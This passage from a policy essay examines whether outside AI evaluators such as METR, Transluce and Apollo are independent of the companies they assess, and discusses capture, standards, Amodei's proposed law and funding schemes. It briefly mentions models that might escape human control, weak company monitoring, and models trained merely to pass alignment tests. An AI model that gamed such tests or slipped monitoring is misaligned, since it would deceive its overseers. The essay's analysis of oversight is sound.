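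In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no without qualification. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these could not legally audit the company. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. When American banks' trial calculations produced worryingly low capital requirements, regulators imposed floors, whereas METR in their position could only have published a report.

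Money seems less likely to bias METR. It took no payment for the eleven-week study, and in August it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If METR depends on Anthropic and OpenAI, it does so mainly for access.

### Company terms and the risk of capture

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators embedded in a company on its terms risk being captured by it. They use the term "independent verification organisation" for a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements.

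They argue that developers can largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work and what the public sees, because developers hold the models, logs and training data. If a company can also decide whether to invite anyone at all, evaluators have to fit in with its priorities. Over time, people may come to regard the questions that interest developers as the natural subject of evaluation. The field could then look independent but work "largely on developers' terms".

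Even if every METR report were honest, evaluators could still spend nearly all their time on whether models might escape human control, while hardly anyone checked whether the same models treated job applicants fairly. Kalkar and colleagues think the small pool of qualified evaluators makes this more likely, because many of them share friends, employers and ideas about risk with the developers' staff.

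Kalkar and colleagues may be underestimating how far evaluators chose these subjects for themselves. METR was founded to study catastrophic risks, so it did not need a developer to direct it to them. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, because several belong to organisations that work on evaluation, and they recommend extending it to the many businesses that use AI.

The usual argument for giving evaluators access is that outsiders learn too little without it. METR would not have known from the public report alone that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. OpenAI's monitoring systems have weaknesses that nobody could have found by chatting with ChatGPT. Anthropic also argues that some information has to be reviewed in private because publishing it would help attackers or competitors.

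Kalkar and colleagues accept most of this, but they object to the developer deciding what the evaluator gets. They quote a description of evaluations limited to developer-selected material as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". In their scheme, the evaluator would record its questions, methods and the evidence it needs before testing begins. A public or independent oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. The company could object and suggest an alternative, but an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

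Under Transluce's published terms, a disagreement about access goes to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the board committee. If Apollo's terms are similar, OpenAI's own leadership decides whether OpenAI has given Apollo enough access. An arbitrator would have made a difference in Apollo's case, because it could have compared that access with the questions both sides had announced in November.

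### Who writes the standards

Even an evaluator with full access needs a standard for judging evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Accountants can audit a company's books because they broadly agree on what a correct set of books looks like. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so two of them could reach different conclusions from the same evidence with no way to show which was right.

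Several bodies are trying to write such standards. In the United States, the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute. The UK's AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, publishes reports on how to conduct evaluations. The Forum resembles the industry groups that wrote the EU's privacy templates, except that no authority has to endorse its work.

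Individual developers write guidance too. OpenAI published a playbook for outside evaluations in May 2026, according to *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (Ellis, 2026). The playbook advises evaluators to go beyond simple questions and answers when they test systems that carry out long tasks. The advice is sensible, and OpenAI has a lot of experience, having let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. However, OpenAI is also advising evaluators on how to assess its own models.

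In July 2024, the US AI Safety Institute published draft guidelines on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, for example to make weapons. In its response that September, METR asked for more guidance on making safeguards robust and on capability elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. The institute's second draft, published in January 2025, added an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk, which probably made the guidelines more useful to evaluators.

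The second draft also put more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Developers that let anyone download their models had long argued for this comparison, which can make a standard less strict. If a new model gives good instructions for making a toxin, but an older free model gives instructions that are nearly as good, the new one adds little risk and its developer has less to do. The EU code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" works in much the same way and has the same weakness, which is that many small increases in risk can add up.

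This does not show that developers weakened the guidelines. Academic researchers had also argued for measuring marginal risk, which is reasonable because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already freely available. The guidelines were voluntary, so either change could affect only developers that chose to follow them.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has also published a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for evaluators' work. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If evaluators all report their conditions in the same way, readers can compare how much each developer allowed, though reporting OpenAI's terms doesn't improve them.

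Many of the same people comment on standards, help write them and apply them. METR belongs to the AI Safety Institute's consortium, works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. It has also tested models for most of the leading developers. Few people have this experience, so governments would be foolish to ignore them. But if METR and the companies share a blind spot, these standards may have it too.

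### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went beyond voluntary agreements and outlined a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would let the government block risky training, and it might make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

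Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge resembles Stigler's concern about rules that keep newcomers out. Anthropic can afford lawyers, security staff and evaluators more easily than a company trying to catch up with it.

The waiting period could also protect whichever company is ahead. If Anthropic is two months ahead of a rival and both have to wait 75 days at the same stage, Anthropic is still two months ahead afterwards. Amodei had already won support for a slowdown in September from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but this doesn't refute Sacks, because large companies might all prefer a race that nobody else can join.

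The plan applies to frontier developers, so a ten-person company that builds an app on someone else's model would not need embedded evaluators. The rules would also constrain Anthropic, which would have to give up control over who inspects it and might have to stop a training run. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would need to show that the plan moves policy away from the public interest. The United States has no general requirement for outside testing of frontier models, so adding one looks like a move toward the public interest, unless the details are bad.

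Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic had earlier floated in Congress would have allowed government action only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" involving at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If evaluators found that a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers and kill 40 patients, the government might have been unable to act. A developer could pass even a very thorough evaluation under such a bill because the threshold for action was so high.

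The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. He does not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have replaced. Overriding state law supports Sacks's accusation more than the demand for outside testing does. A company can sincerely want evaluators in its offices and also prefer one federal law to several stricter state laws.

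### Ways to keep evaluators independent

American legislators have started to set rules for the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues list several laws and bills, and these four show the main approaches.

| Law or bill | Status | Who has to be assessed | Who approves the evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody named, but they must be competent and financially independent |
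| California SB 813 | Passed | Nobody | A state agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed | Nobody | A state department, for up to five organisations |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress | Very large frontier developers, every six months | The US Department of Commerce |

California's law provides for accredited evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. Accreditation could still help by excluding firms that know nothing about AI or that own shares in the developer they assess. Connecticut also gives companies a reason to take part by letting those that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This makes it more important who sets the pass mark, because companies that expect to be sued could favor a lenient evaluator.

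Accreditation can also keep out new evaluators. If the agency asks for five years' experience with frontier models, it may approve only the organisations that developers have already invited to evaluate their models. Ohio legislators have proposed a licence that the state could revoke if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. This would at least stop early entrants from keeping their position automatically.

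Kalkar and colleagues recommend paying evaluators from a pooled fund, so that their pay doesn't come directly from the companies they assess. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one developer. A harsh report could cost it 40% of its income. If a fund paid the same fee whatever the report concluded, the developer would no longer have that influence over it. The fund would also keep a reserve to pay for a second panel of evaluators when a company disputed a finding.

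Pooled funding would help commercial evaluators most. It would do less for METR and Transluce, which took no fees for their recent work at Anthropic and OpenAI but would have little to assess if the companies denied them access. They need a right of access that a company can't withdraw after a bad report. Cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's protocols include, may help with another kind of dependence, since an evaluator who hopes to join a company soon has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

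Publication could be guaranteed without requiring companies to reveal everything. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company and an oversight body get the full report, and that the public always gets a statement of what the evaluators examined, what they concluded and what they couldn't assess. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so a company could not improve its rating by withholding records. Evaluators can also judge the redactions. In its March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR considered how much the company had removed and whether its reasons were good.

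Evaluators could also choose which evidence to look at. Under the OpenAI agreement, METR sets its own priorities, but only within one selected training run. Suppose a developer has done 12 large runs and a serious fault appeared in three of them. If the developer picks one of the other nine, the evaluator will miss the fault, however good its methods are. An evaluator that draws four of the 12 at random has about a 75% chance of including at least one faulty run.
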